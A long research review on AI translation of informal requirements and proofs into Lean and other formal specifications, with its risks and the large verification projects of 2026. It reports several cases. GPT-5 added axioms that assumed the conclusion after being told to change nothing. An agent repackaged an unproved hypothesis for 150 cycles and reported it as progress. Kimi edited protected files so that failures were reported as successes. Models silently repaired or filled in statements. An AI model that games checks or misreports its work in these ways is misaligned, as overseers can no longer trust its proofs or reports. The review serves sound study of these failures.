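Suppose the judge accepts 10 percent of wrong translations and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 of those and 70 correct ones, so 79 percent of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of those and 99 correct ones, so only 8 percent of its rejections are real errors. A team that uses an AI judge to check a very good translator should therefore expect most rejections to be false alarms, and the judge will still miss some errors. Nobody reviewed the newer models' accepted translations, so the overall error rate of these models is unknown. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

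Zhang and colleagues list 18 defective statements among the 227, including nine that are false as the textbook states them. For three of these nine, Claude Opus 5.5 added a missing condition that made the statement true, while GPT-6 Astra translated it literally. GPT-5.2 rejected the repairs and gave the literal versions a 10, but on a fourth false statement it did the reverse. If the text were a safety requirement, its author would presumably want to know about the defect, and neither a silent repair nor a silent literal translation would reveal it.

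Judging a translation is easier when there is a trusted formal version to compare it with. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), two AI judges assessed 9,022 candidate translations. They agreed 94.0 percent of the time on whether a candidate matched the Lean that a human project had written, but only 83.2 percent of the time on whether it matched the informal text. A candidate can also match one and not the other, as when one translated its sentence correctly but did not match the project's lemma, which covered only a special case. A new safety requirement would usually have no trusted formal version, so the judges would have to compare candidates with the informal text, where they agree less.

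### Translations that make a proof possible

Zhang and colleagues' agent did not have to prove its statements. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studies what happens when a mistranslation would make a proof possible. It defines formalization gaming as a mistranslation enabling a proof that would have failed with a faithful translation, whether or not the mistranslation was intentional.

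Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has a few English premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. With no library to rely on, the models wrote their own axioms to represent the premises, and one wrong axiom can be enough to prove the conclusion.

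At first, the models wrote the axioms, the statement and the proof together. In the baseline condition, they chose their own answer. In the directed condition, Kim and colleagues ran each problem twice, asking once for a proof that the conclusion was true and once for a proof that it was false. The model could report failure in either run. A "nudged" condition added a hint that a literal translation of the premises might not be enough.

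Between 87 and 99 percent of these files compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. In the baseline, 94 to 98 percent of the models' definite answers were correct, and models that had to argue for the wrong answer mostly reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 124 wrong answers that came with compiled proofs and classified the formalization as faithful in 95.

There is some reason to doubt that figure. A valid proof from faithful axioms should give the right answer unless the problem itself is faulty. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty FOLIO problems, seven of which had contradictory premises, from which anything follows. But the judge also missed real mismatches. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 formalized "a design by Max" in the conclusion as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the change of meaning. The model mentioned this reading in its reasoning trace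 and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but its final answer was "true". The correct answer was "false".

The other 29 wrong answers rested on unfaithful formalizations. They made up 12 of the 75 wrong answers in the baseline and directed conditions and 17 of the 49 in the nudged condition, so the hint may well have encouraged some mistranslation. The directed condition also tested faithfulness, because a faithful translation of consistent premises cannot support proofs of both "true" and "false". After Kim and colleagues removed the faulty problems, at most four such contradictions remained in FOLIO. In Multi-LogiEval, they attributed 27 contradictions to unfaithful translation and 33 to features of the dataset, such as ambiguous questions.

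Kim and colleagues then divided the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement, then received them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else, although no software prevented changes. GPT-5 added axioms 107 times in 909 runs. Excluding two faulty problems left 105 cases. In 59 of them, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion. In another 17 it added common knowledge that the premises did not mention, in 13 it added something with no basis, and in 12 it introduced a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof.

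DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms in the second stage. It made its errors earlier, in the translation. In one FOLIO problem, for example, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 treated "in Tokyo" as a place, had no rule connecting the place with the event, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" even though its proof compiled. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the Olympics themselves, which made it identical to the conclusion, after noting in its trace that this reading would make the theorem trivial. It answered "true", which was correct.

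Kim and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1's translation as unfaithful, but most readers would probably take the premise to be about the Olympics. That reading was reasonable but also convenient, and the formal file doesn't show that the model had considered another. A program can find GPT-5's extra axioms by comparing the files from the two stages, but it cannot find DeepSeek-R1's choice of reading because there is no earlier formal file to compare with.

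### Changed numbers and missing steps

Bastounis and colleagues saw GPT-6 Astra correct a faulty factorization without being asked. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) measured how often AI systems make such corrections. It tested seven systems on 744 problems, mostly from school competitions, each with an English proof. Four were small models built to prove theorems in Lean, one was the general-purpose Gemini-3.1-Pro, and two, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were designed to translate whole proofs.

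Gui and colleagues made 2,637 small edits to the English texts. Some changed a number or replaced a symbol with its opposite. For example, if a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation should keep the 16 so that Lean can expose the error. Other edits deleted the justification for a step, and a faithful translation should leave that gap.

The systems mostly restored the original. Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled each output as following the edit or not, and Gui and colleagues calculated the percentages from the outputs it could classify. When the edit changed a number or symbol in the proof, the five systems not designed for translating proofs followed it 6.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.8 percent for ProofBridge and 26.1 percent for ProofFlow. In one proof, an edit changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", but ProofBridge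 still wrote `4 = 2 ^ 2`. On the competition problems in the miniF2F dataset, the systems also filled in 57 to 86 percent of the deleted justifications.

The results for edits to the statement matter more for specifications:

| Edits followed, miniF2F | Number in proof | Symbol in proof | Number in statement | Symbol in statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
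| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 23.3% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro restored the original statement in more than three-quarters of cases, perhaps because it recognised the problem or worked out what the statement should have been. If a hospital set an alarm at an unusual heart rate because its patients were athletes, a translator that made the same kind of correction might write down the usual limit instead, and the formal requirement would still look sensible.

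The experiment probably exaggerates this risk. It used famous competition problems, which often become false when edited, and its prompts asked for Lean code that compiles. A system that copies a false step can produce such code only by leaving that step unproved. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that results might improve with prompts or training that reward keeping errors visible.

They also paraphrased each problem and its proof in four ways without changing the mathematics. The paraphrasing changed the results of all seven systems, although it should not affect a translator. On miniF2F, Gemini-3.1-Pro produced a fully correct translation for between 17.2 and 22.5 percent of the problems, depending on the wording. ProofBridge was 4.1 points ahead of it on the original wording but behind it on all four paraphrases. Paraphrasing can therefore be an easy test, since two wordings of one requirement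 should give equivalent formulas. If they do not, at least one formula is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous.

### Placeholders in nine human projects

The researchers in these experiments chose what the AI system should translate, but in larger projects people increasingly let agents decide what to work on. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) studied such decisions by replaying the history of nine public Lean projects, including Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem.

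Each project is a sequence of more than 50 saved changes, or commits. For every commit that changed Lean code, except merges of separate lines of work, Gyevnár and DeDeo restored the project to its state just before the commit and removed all later versions. They told an AI agent to "take the next step in advancing this project" and compared its changes with the human's. They did this with three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

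When the agents modified existing definitions and theorems, they mostly chose ones that contained the placeholder `sorry`. These made up 92 percent of the ones Claude modified, 80 percent for Gemini and 59 percent for GPT-5.2, compared with 19 percent for the humans. The agents also deleted far less than the humans, who removed 4,913 definitions and theorems over the whole replay. No agent removed more than 618.

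People leave a `sorry` in their code when a proof is routine but tedious, when it needs a result that nobody has formalized yet, when they know the statement is false as written, or when they are waiting for a decision about the overall argument. In the last two cases, somebody still has to settle what the statement should be. Gyevnár and DeDeo found that people later changed the signature, the part that states what has to be proved, in between 25 percent (GPT-5.2) and 48 percent (Claude) of the `sorry` declarations that the agents chose to edit. Some of these changes may have been cosmetic, and one would need the rate for the placeholders the agents left alone to know whether they chose badly.

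For a specification, it matters whether the placeholder is in a proof or a definition. If an agent completes the proof of a provisional theorem, the theorem's meaning doesn't change, and the worst outcome is usually wasted work. But an engineer might write `def maxDose : ℝ := sorry` because the doctors have not agreed on a maximum dose. An agent that replaces this `sorry` with 50 has made the doctors' decision for them, and Lean no longer displays a warning.

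The vague prompt limits what the replay can show about the agents' judgment. Filling gaps is a reasonable way to "take the next step", since a finished project must not contain any `sorry`, and the agents weren't told which gaps to leave open. Human contributors may have known of plans that were not in the files. The results therefore show what these agents do by default. An agent given a list of undecided questions, or told to ask before filling a placeholder, might behave quite differently. The nine projects are also older than the models, which may have seen the later versions in training. Gyevnár and DeDeo argue that this would make the agents look more like the humans, so the real differences could be larger.

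### An assumption repackaged for 150 cycles

An agent can also remove every `sorry` and still leave the hard part unproved. Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, describes such a case from early experiments that led to Trellis, a system for formalizing research papers. One agent worked on a theorem while another reviewed its progress. The file grew to thousands of lines, and nearly every lemma in it derived its conclusion from an unproved hypothesis. For about 150 cycles, the agent renamed and repackaged that hypothesis and reported each new version as progress. In simplified form, such a file might contain:

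```
theorem step1 (h : Gap1) : Target
theorem step2 (h : Gap2) : Gap1
theorem step3 (h : Gap3) : Gap2
```

If Gap1, Gap2 and Gap3 are the same claim under different names, each theorem is easy to prove, but none makes progress toward the target. Lean's list of axioms would not reveal the problem, because a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement, not an axiom. A reader has to check what the final theorem assumes. A proof that a vehicle never hits anyone could have the same flaw if it assumed that the vehicle's planner always leaves enough room to stop and nobody had verified the planner.

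Pegden also reports that in an early experiment on the maximum size of a family of sets, a single unfaithful definition deep in the code undermined all the results the agents were supposed to formalize. These accounts are a developer's recollections of systems he later replaced. They show that such failures happen, but not how common they are, because he doesn't report how many runs went well.

### Telling error, ambiguity and exploitation apart

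An unfaithful formula can have different causes, which call for different remedies. If the text has one reasonable meaning and the translator misses it, the cause is error, and a better translator would help. If the text is ambiguous, even a perfect translator has to choose a reading, so somebody should ask the author which one was meant. The third cause is exploitation, where the translator chooses a reading or adds an assumption because it makes the task easier to complete. A better translator might exploit the task more skilfully, so the remedy is to remove the opportunity, for instance by locking the statement once people have approved it.

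A researcher trying to establish exploitation has to show that the translation depends on what the system gains from it. Kim and colleagues came closest by asking for opposite conclusions from the same premises. GPT-5's added axioms also fit the description of exploitation, since they broke an explicit instruction and tended to appear after a proof had failed. It is less clear whether GPT-5 added them deliberately. In the Olympics problem, it did not use its invalid proof to claim an answer.

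| Design | Error | Ambiguity | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges with human audits (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, and gives a rate | Partly, through defective statements and disagreements among reviewers | No, because the incentive never varied |
| Proofs of opposite answers (Kim and colleagues) | Only if it produces a wrong answer or two conflicting proofs | Partly, but ambiguity can look like gaming | Partly |
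| Comparison of two stages (Kim and colleagues) | Not if it is in the original translation | No | Yes, if the system changes the axioms or the statement |
| Edited proofs (Gui and colleagues) | Yes, because the expected output is known | No | No, since a habit of correcting errors looks the same as a repair made to satisfy Lean |
| Replay of human projects (Gyevnár and DeDeo) | No | Indirectly, if people later change a statement | No |
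| Case report (Pegden) | Shows an example | No | Shows work that passed for progress, but not why |

Ambiguity gets the least attention in these designs. Most of the benchmarks consist of textbook and competition problems, whose writers had tried to make them precise, and the researchers treated the remaining unclear problems as defects. Safety requirements often come from people who have not yet settled what they mean, so a translator that does well on textbook problems could still make many unstated choices about what a requirement means.

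## Evidence from verified software, and how far the experience of mathematics carries over

Software developers also have to turn English into formal specifications, and their descriptions are usually less precise than a textbook theorem. The CLEVER benchmark contains 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had AI agents work through all of it and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong.

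### Errors in half of a benchmark's specifications

An AI system taking the CLEVER test reads the English description, writes its own Lean specification and must prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification. Sosso and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and let them report that a task was impossible because a specification was wrong. The agents had to give reasons, typically a concrete counterexample.

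Sosso and colleagues compiled the list of 80 by inspecting Claude's reports by hand. They then sent every finding to the benchmark's creators, who accepted all 80, which is good confirmation because they were admitting mistakes in their own work. The audit also covered the complete benchmark, so it gives an actual error rate for CLEVER, which the audits of published mathematics could not do for their material. Specifications for industrial software probably get more review than benchmark entries, so their error rate may be much lower.

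| Error in the reference | Problems | Example or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Midrange instead of median |
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | No program can satisfy it for invalid inputs |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Lean groups the parts differently than the writer intended |
| Missing constraint | 8 | Nothing about the order of tied items |
| "For every" over impossible inputs | 7 | A list must have length n even when n is negative |
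| Missing edge case | 4 | Nothing about the empty list |
| Truncated arithmetic | 4 | Subtraction stops at zero |
| Access beyond the end of a list | 4 | Lean supplies a default value |
| Mismatched types | 3 | Natural numbers mixed with integers |
| "Or" with a part that is trivially true | 3 | A trivial program passes |
| "There is" with a trivial example | 2 | The empty set qualifies |
| Extra constraint | 2 | A tolerance that is too tight |

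Five of the 80 problems have two kinds of error, so the counts for each kind add up to 85. In 48 problems, the writer made a mistake expressing the requirement in Lean. Suppose a program should return the square root of a non-negative number. If the specification for every number x is "x ≥ 0 and the result is √x", no program can meet it, because x ≥ 0 is false for x = −1. The writer needed "if x ≥ 0, then the result is √x".

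Missing parentheses can have the opposite effect. Suppose a program should return a list of the same length as its input, with every entry doubled:

```
intended:  ∀ i, out.length = inp.length ∧ (i < inp.length → out[i]! = 2 * inp[i]!)
written:   ∀ i, out.length = inp.length ∧ i < inp.length → out[i]! = 2 * inp[i]!
```

In Lean, "and" binds more tightly than "if … then", so the second line requires doubling only if the lengths match. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

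Claude made fewer errors than the human writers, and they were of different kinds. In its first run, it attributed a failed equivalence proof to its own specification in 10 of the 161 problems. After Sosso and colleagues added general guidelines, examples and test cases, this number fell to 2. Claude rarely made mistakes because of Lean's rules, and most of its mistakes in the first run were missing constraints. These numbers depend largely on Claude's own judgment, so they may omit errors it could not recognise.

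For another 13 problems, the reference was sound, but the English also supported a different reading. One description in the benchmark specifies dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves unclear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for all the admissible readings, up to four per problem. One of these readings matched the reference in nine of the 24 problems where the reference was sound but Claude's guided attempt had not matched it.

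### What a successful proof reveals about the specification

A proof of a hard theorem is some evidence that its statement is right, as Buzzard argued for the finite simple groups. CLEVER makes it possible to test how well this reasoning works for software. Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the reference for 104 of the 161 problems. The audit shows which references were sound:

| Reference specification | All 161 problems | The 104 with a proof |
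|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 (50%) | 70 (67%) |
| Too weak | 17 (11%) | 13 (13%) |
| Flawed in another way | 64 (40%) | 21 (20%) |

Specifications with a successful proof were more likely to be sound. The share that were too weak was no smaller among them, but the share with other flaws was half as large. GPT-5.4's results show the same pattern, with proofs for 13 of the 17 weak references and 20 of the other 64. Sosso and colleagues inferred from the type of error which references were too weak, and they call this analysis exploratory. The other 64 probably include some weak ones, since missing parentheses can also weaken a specification.

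The cryptography company Succinct found an error in 30 pages of mathematics when it tried to prove a claim about one of its own protocols. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the protocol had a slightly weaker form of privacy than the company had claimed. If the claim had been too weak instead of too strong, the proof would have succeeded.

An AI translator can also create the weakness itself, as in the formalization gaming that Kim and colleagues studied. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on the blog of the company Runtime Verification, give an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. It gives a translator the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. One translator wrote:

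```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem's assumption can never hold, and Lean can prove the theorem. If x had been a real number, the theorem would have been false, which would have revealed the error.

In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi often edited parts of the file it had been told to leave alone. For instance, it added a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote the specification, and some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. To undo these edits, Sosso and colleagues used a program that compared the file with the original and restored the protected text.

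Some weak specifications are easy to detect automatically. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes a check for Dafny, a programming language in which an `ensures` clause states what code guarantees. The check requires at least one such clause to mention a property defined in the accompanying specification. This catches programs that are verified without proving any of the specified properties, but it misses a property defined as `true`, which every program satisfies.

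Comparing two specifications can fail in a similar way. CLEVER defines two specifications as equivalent if any program that meets either one on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs. Two specifications that no program can meet are therefore equivalent, whatever they describe. Claude proved two such empty equivalences. Requiring a program that meets each specification would have ruled them out.

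Mathematicians also catch weak statements by using them. A lemma that claims too little will sooner or later fail to support a proof that needs it. The same happens inside a verified program. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires its output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A programmer who tries to prove that a median found with this function is correct will get stuck and discover the omission. But usually nobody proves anything further from the top-level safety requirement, so this check is missing where the formal requirement has to match what people intended.

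### What the large software proofs of 2026 covered

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes that people use "formally verified software" to mean many different things. The largest projects of autumn 2026 differ mainly in where their specifications came from.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on work with the startup Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody had to write a specification for each library, because the libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library and check for failures. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*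 (2026), a Russian news report, software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq to prove them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that a program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code). A fuzz test tries only some of these inputs. The proofs cover 239 entry points and assume a formal model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

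This is a large practical gain, and it works because almost everybody agrees that a library should not crash. But the property does not describe what the library is for. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file would exit normally and pass, unless one of the assertions caught the error. The guarantee also depends on the test. If its author made it skip inputs longer than 1,000 bytes, the theorem would still be true for longer inputs, even though the library never read them.

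Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) deals with errors that a proof that software won't crash can miss. It defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login page can accept an expired password without crashing.

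To prove more than the absence of crashes, a team needs a fuller account of correct behaviour. For some software, a published standard provides one. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format. Microsoft verified the cryptographic algorithms ML-KEM and SHA3 in the library that Windows uses. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a division of labour in which people review the formal versions of the standards and the main properties, and agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties.

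Google DeepMind took a similar approach to the messaging protocol Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes Lean specifications under human guidance, and other agents that prove them without human help. Lean's kernel must check each proof against the approved specification. The specified properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. The trusted text is only 0.4 percent as long as the proofs, but more than twice as long as the statement of the Hodge conjecture.

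### Experts choose the property, AI writes the proof

Banks and cloud services keep copies of the same data on several machines, and a consensus protocol makes the machines agree on the order of commands even if some of them fail. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, describes an AI agent that invents such protocols, implements them, measures their speed and proves in Lean that they satisfy a safety property experts had already settled.

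Every candidate must satisfy the same property, linearizability, which requires the responses clients receive to be consistent with a single machine carrying out their commands one at a time, in an order that respects real time. If one client gets confirmation that an account balance is now 50, a client who asks afterwards must not get the old balance. The researchers' framework supplied this definition, reference specifications and libraries of proofs. The agent had to model its own design in Lean and prove that the model satisfied the definition.

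In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $198.69, the agent found and verified a protocol that responded faster on average than the best existing alternatives when clients were both reading and writing data. Lean formalization also exposed four previously unreported safety vulnerabilities in published protocols. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that the work still needs a human expert in consensus protocols before, during and after the search.

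Linearizability was an unusually good property to start from, since researchers have used it for decades. Even so, the verification work had to use a corrected version of the definition, by Sela and colleagues. When a company writes a safety requirement for a new AI system, people will not have had decades to find mistakes in it.

The proofs also leave out liveness, the requirement that clients eventually get an answer. A protocol that never answers is linearizable because it gives no inconsistent answers. Liveness failures appeared in a preliminary experiment in which Burgelin and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent an existing codebase and asked it for faster protocols over 20 rounds. Between rounds 3 and 14, its candidates could become unavailable even though most of the machines were still working, and linearizability alone would not have excluded them.

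### The environment is part of the specification

A theorem about prime numbers needs only a definition that mathematicians already share, but a theorem about a machine also needs a description of the machine and its surroundings. Tolmach and Klaus illustrate this with a queue that several parts of a program use at once. The meaning of a theorem that the queue works depends on which operations happen in a single step, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which of several properties the queue should have. Somebody has to decide these things before anybody can prove the theorem.

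Errors can then enter through whatever the model leaves out. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified Lean implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million executions, in which the application code had no memory errors and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs cover. This is impressive evidence for the proofs, but a user could have run a program with correct proofs and still been exposed to an attack.

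When an AI system writes a formal model of software, the model may describe a different system. Tolmach and Klaus report that the SysMoBench benchmark team asked Claude to model the consensus code in etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original research paper on the consensus protocol etcd uses. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI models, the specifications in this benchmark scored near 100 percent on syntax and about 46 percent on agreement with the real code.

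Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model by fixed rules, so that anyone who finds a bug in a rule can correct every translation that used it. Their company works in formal verification and benefits if customers agree, but the argument is sound. This approach helps only where there is code to translate. Somebody has to write a model of wet roads or tired nurses by hand and decide what it may ignore.

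### Whether most systems have a specification at all

All of these projects began with something that people could formalize. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the verification company Galois, argues that most systems offer nothing of the kind, and that there is reason to believe nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for them. According to the essay, engineers could verify a compiler as large as GCC if they had enough money, because they know what a compiler should do, but nobody could verify a web browser at any price, because nobody can state precisely what a browser is.

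According to Galois, useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about, describe a clear boundary between the system and everything else, have the agreement of both designers and users, and change little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) have specifications like this, and they are also the success stories of formal verification.

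The essay's main example is PDF, which proved hard to specify even though it has a maintained standard and many implementations. Users blame their PDF reader if a file does not open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each a little differently. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection as good or bad. After several years of work with the PDF Association, the company had a formal specification that did not match what real readers do or settle what they should do.

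Clients often had too many specifications. They might have a two-slide presentation, a 7,000-page requirements document, or both. When Galois found that the system didn't match the document, the client might reply that the difference didn't matter, or that they had changed that six months ago. When Galois asked whether the specification should allow some behaviour, the client had often never considered the situation.

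This matches the silent choices in AI translations, but it makes the remedy of asking the author look harder. Asking works if the author has an answer or can decide on one, but a requirement may have several authors who disagree. Suppose an AI system adjusts drug doses in a hospital. The pharmacists want a fixed maximum, while the intensive-care doctors need to exceed it in emergencies. Mathematicians who disagree about a definition can keep both under different names, as they did with the Riemann and Lebesgue integrals, but the hospital has one system, so someone needs the authority to decide.

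One possible economic reply is that AI will make proofs cheap enough for people to verify much more software. Kleppmann (2025) expects this in *Prediction*, and says he would then prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code. The Galois essay largely accepts the premise. It predicts that cheap proofs will let people quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, but that they will then be stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

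A better reply is that people don't need a complete specification. The Galois essay itself calls a test case a limited specification and recommends looking for other partial specifications that are as immediately useful. Anthropic and Theorem did almost exactly this when they turned fuzz tests into theorems about 123 libraries. Many safety requirements are also partial. For example, a hospital can require that a pump never exceed a certain dose without first defining good medical care.

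The boundary between software that is easy to specify and software that is hard to specify also moves. According to a footnote in the essay, compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only because of half a century of work on the necessary tools. AI could speed up such work, as it has sped up proofs. But so far, the large successes of 2026 fit the essay's prediction. Signal and SymCrypt are cryptographic software, zlib has a published format, and consensus protocols have linearizability as a correctness condition. The fuzz-test proofs cover a wider range of software, but only by proving properties that are the same for every program.

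### Formal rules for AI agents and their outputs

The same division appears in attempts to formalize rules for AI systems and other complex machines. Requirements about recorded quantities are the most promising candidates for formalization. Wang, Farrell and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn natural-language requirements for nine Lockheed Martin systems into properties that a program verifier can check (*Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*). The software in these cyber-physical systems controls physical equipment, so a requirement can refer to the software's input and output signals.

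Access rules suit AI agents for the same reason. If an agent has to request permission for every action, software can check each request against a rule in a language such as Cedar without understanding how the agent reached its decision. But the rule covers only the actions it names. Suppose a company forbids an agent to email customer records but lets it edit a document that outsiders can read. The agent can paste the records into that document without breaking the email rule. "Customer data stays inside the company" is a requirement about where information ends up, which is much harder to specify than a list of forbidden requests.

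Amazon also sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a company's policy documents into logical rules and tests a chatbot's answers against them. The software translates the policy once, and people can review the result before it is used. But it also translates each answer while the customer is waiting. Suppose an airline allows refunds within 24 hours of booking, and a chatbot tells a customer, "You booked yesterday, so you can get a refund." To check this, the software must convert "yesterday" into a number of hours. If it uses 24, the answer passes, although the customer may have booked 40 hours ago.

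Avoiding harm is a different matter, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. The formula itself is short:

```
∀ answer a, ∀ user u:   ¬ harmful(a, u)
```

All the difficulty is in defining `harmful`. For example, advice to fast for a day may suit one person but endanger someone with diabetes.

A developer could make the formula checkable by defining `harmful` as a score above 0.5 from an AI classifier. A program that blocks every answer above that score would satisfy the formula, and this would be easy to prove. If the classifier scored the advice to fast at 0.3 because its input did not mention the diabetes, the system would send the advice and still meet its specification.

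## Trials of methods that expose and test hidden choices

Anyone who reads the definition of `harmful` can see that a developer has replaced harm with a classifier score. Most hidden choices are harder to spot, and researchers have tried several ways to expose them. Some methods make the translator settle choices one at a time before writing the final formula. Others start from a finished formula and look for signs that it means something nobody intended.

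### Intermediate languages

A translator that goes straight from English to Lean makes all its choices at once. Hui, Xie and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate language in *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language*. A language model first rewrites the text in this "relaxed" language, which a computer can parse but which keeps many ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing. A program then translates the result into a strict core language in small steps, consulting a language model only for cases its own rules don't cover.

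One step resolves ambiguous notation such as |t|, which means the absolute value if t is a number and the number of elements if t is a set. The program collects clues from the text, such as the phrase "for every real number t" or an operation that only works on sets. It picks the meaning itself if the clues leave only one, but if several remain, a language model chooses among them and cannot add another.

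Another step turns problems that ask for an answer into statements to prove, which a proof assistant requires. For the problem "find all x such that x² = 4", the language model proposes a set S of answers, and the program adds the claim that x is in S exactly when x² = 4. If the model proposes only {2}, the proof fails because −2 also solves the equation.

Variable scope is subtler because mathematicians write f(x) = f(−x) without specifying whether they mean one particular x or every x. In one of Hui and colleagues' examples, this line follows from an earlier formula for f(x), but only if that formula holds for every real x, since the value of f at x does not determine its value at −x. The language model marks both lines as falling under "for every real x". A checker then confirms that each free variable is covered by some scope and that the model changed nothing else.

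The check on the answer set tests meaning, because a wrong set makes the proof fail. The scope check tests only form, so it would accept "for some x" where the author meant "for every x". No check catches a model that picks the wrong meaning of |t| from the list, although a reader can see that the model chose from a list.

Hui and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 textbook problems. For 83.6 percent of the remaining problems, the model produced usable relaxed text on its first attempt. Text counted as usable if the program could derive well-defined proof tasks from it, whether or not those tasks matched the textbook. The trial therefore shows that models can learn the language, but it does not show that they mistranslate less often when they use it.

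Other work provides some evidence that dividing translation into separate steps changes what a translator does. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, had a model formalize 300 competition problems, nearly all of which ask for an unknown answer. When the model wrote each Lean statement in one go, an AI auditor found a guessed answer in 72.6 percent of the statements, and 46.2 percent of the guesses in statements that compiled were false. Telling the model not to solve the problems lowered the share with guessed answers only to 63.0 percent, but dividing the work among four stages lowered it to 1.0 percent. A translator that guesses in the same way might supply a number when a requirement leaves the maximum dose for the pharmacists to determine.

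With NASA's FRET, an earlier tool for requirements engineers, a person writes the strict version as a structured English sentence, with separate places for the scope, the triggering condition, the timing and the response. The alarm requirement could become "In normal operation, when an alarm sounds, the control room shall, within 2 minutes, satisfy acknowledged." NASA's slides on the tool include the question "Instantly, or within a time limit?", which the original alarm requirement left open. FRET gives each sentence one formal meaning, explains that meaning in several forms, and analyses whether the requirements are consistent with each other.

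FRET's fields cover only what its designers foresaw. There is no field for stating whether one operator must acknowledge every alarm, or what a subtraction returns when the result would be negative.

### Linking phrases to formal text

ProofNet, an expert-curated benchmark, contains a theorem about a vector space V from a linear algebra textbook. Earlier in the book, the author explains that the scalars may be real or complex. The Lean version covers only the complex case, and a reader who compares it with the theorem alone cannot see the error, because the theorem doesn't mention scalars.

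Feng, Mao and colleagues used this case in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (October 2026) to argue for aligning the text with the Lean code phrase by phrase. The reviewer links each phrase in the theorem, the surrounding text or a list of stated assumptions to the piece of Lean that expresses it, and labels each link faithful or unfaithful. A missing condition shows up as a phrase whose link has no Lean at the other end. A piece of Lean with no matching phrase also gets a link with one empty end, and silent choices would likely show up this way.

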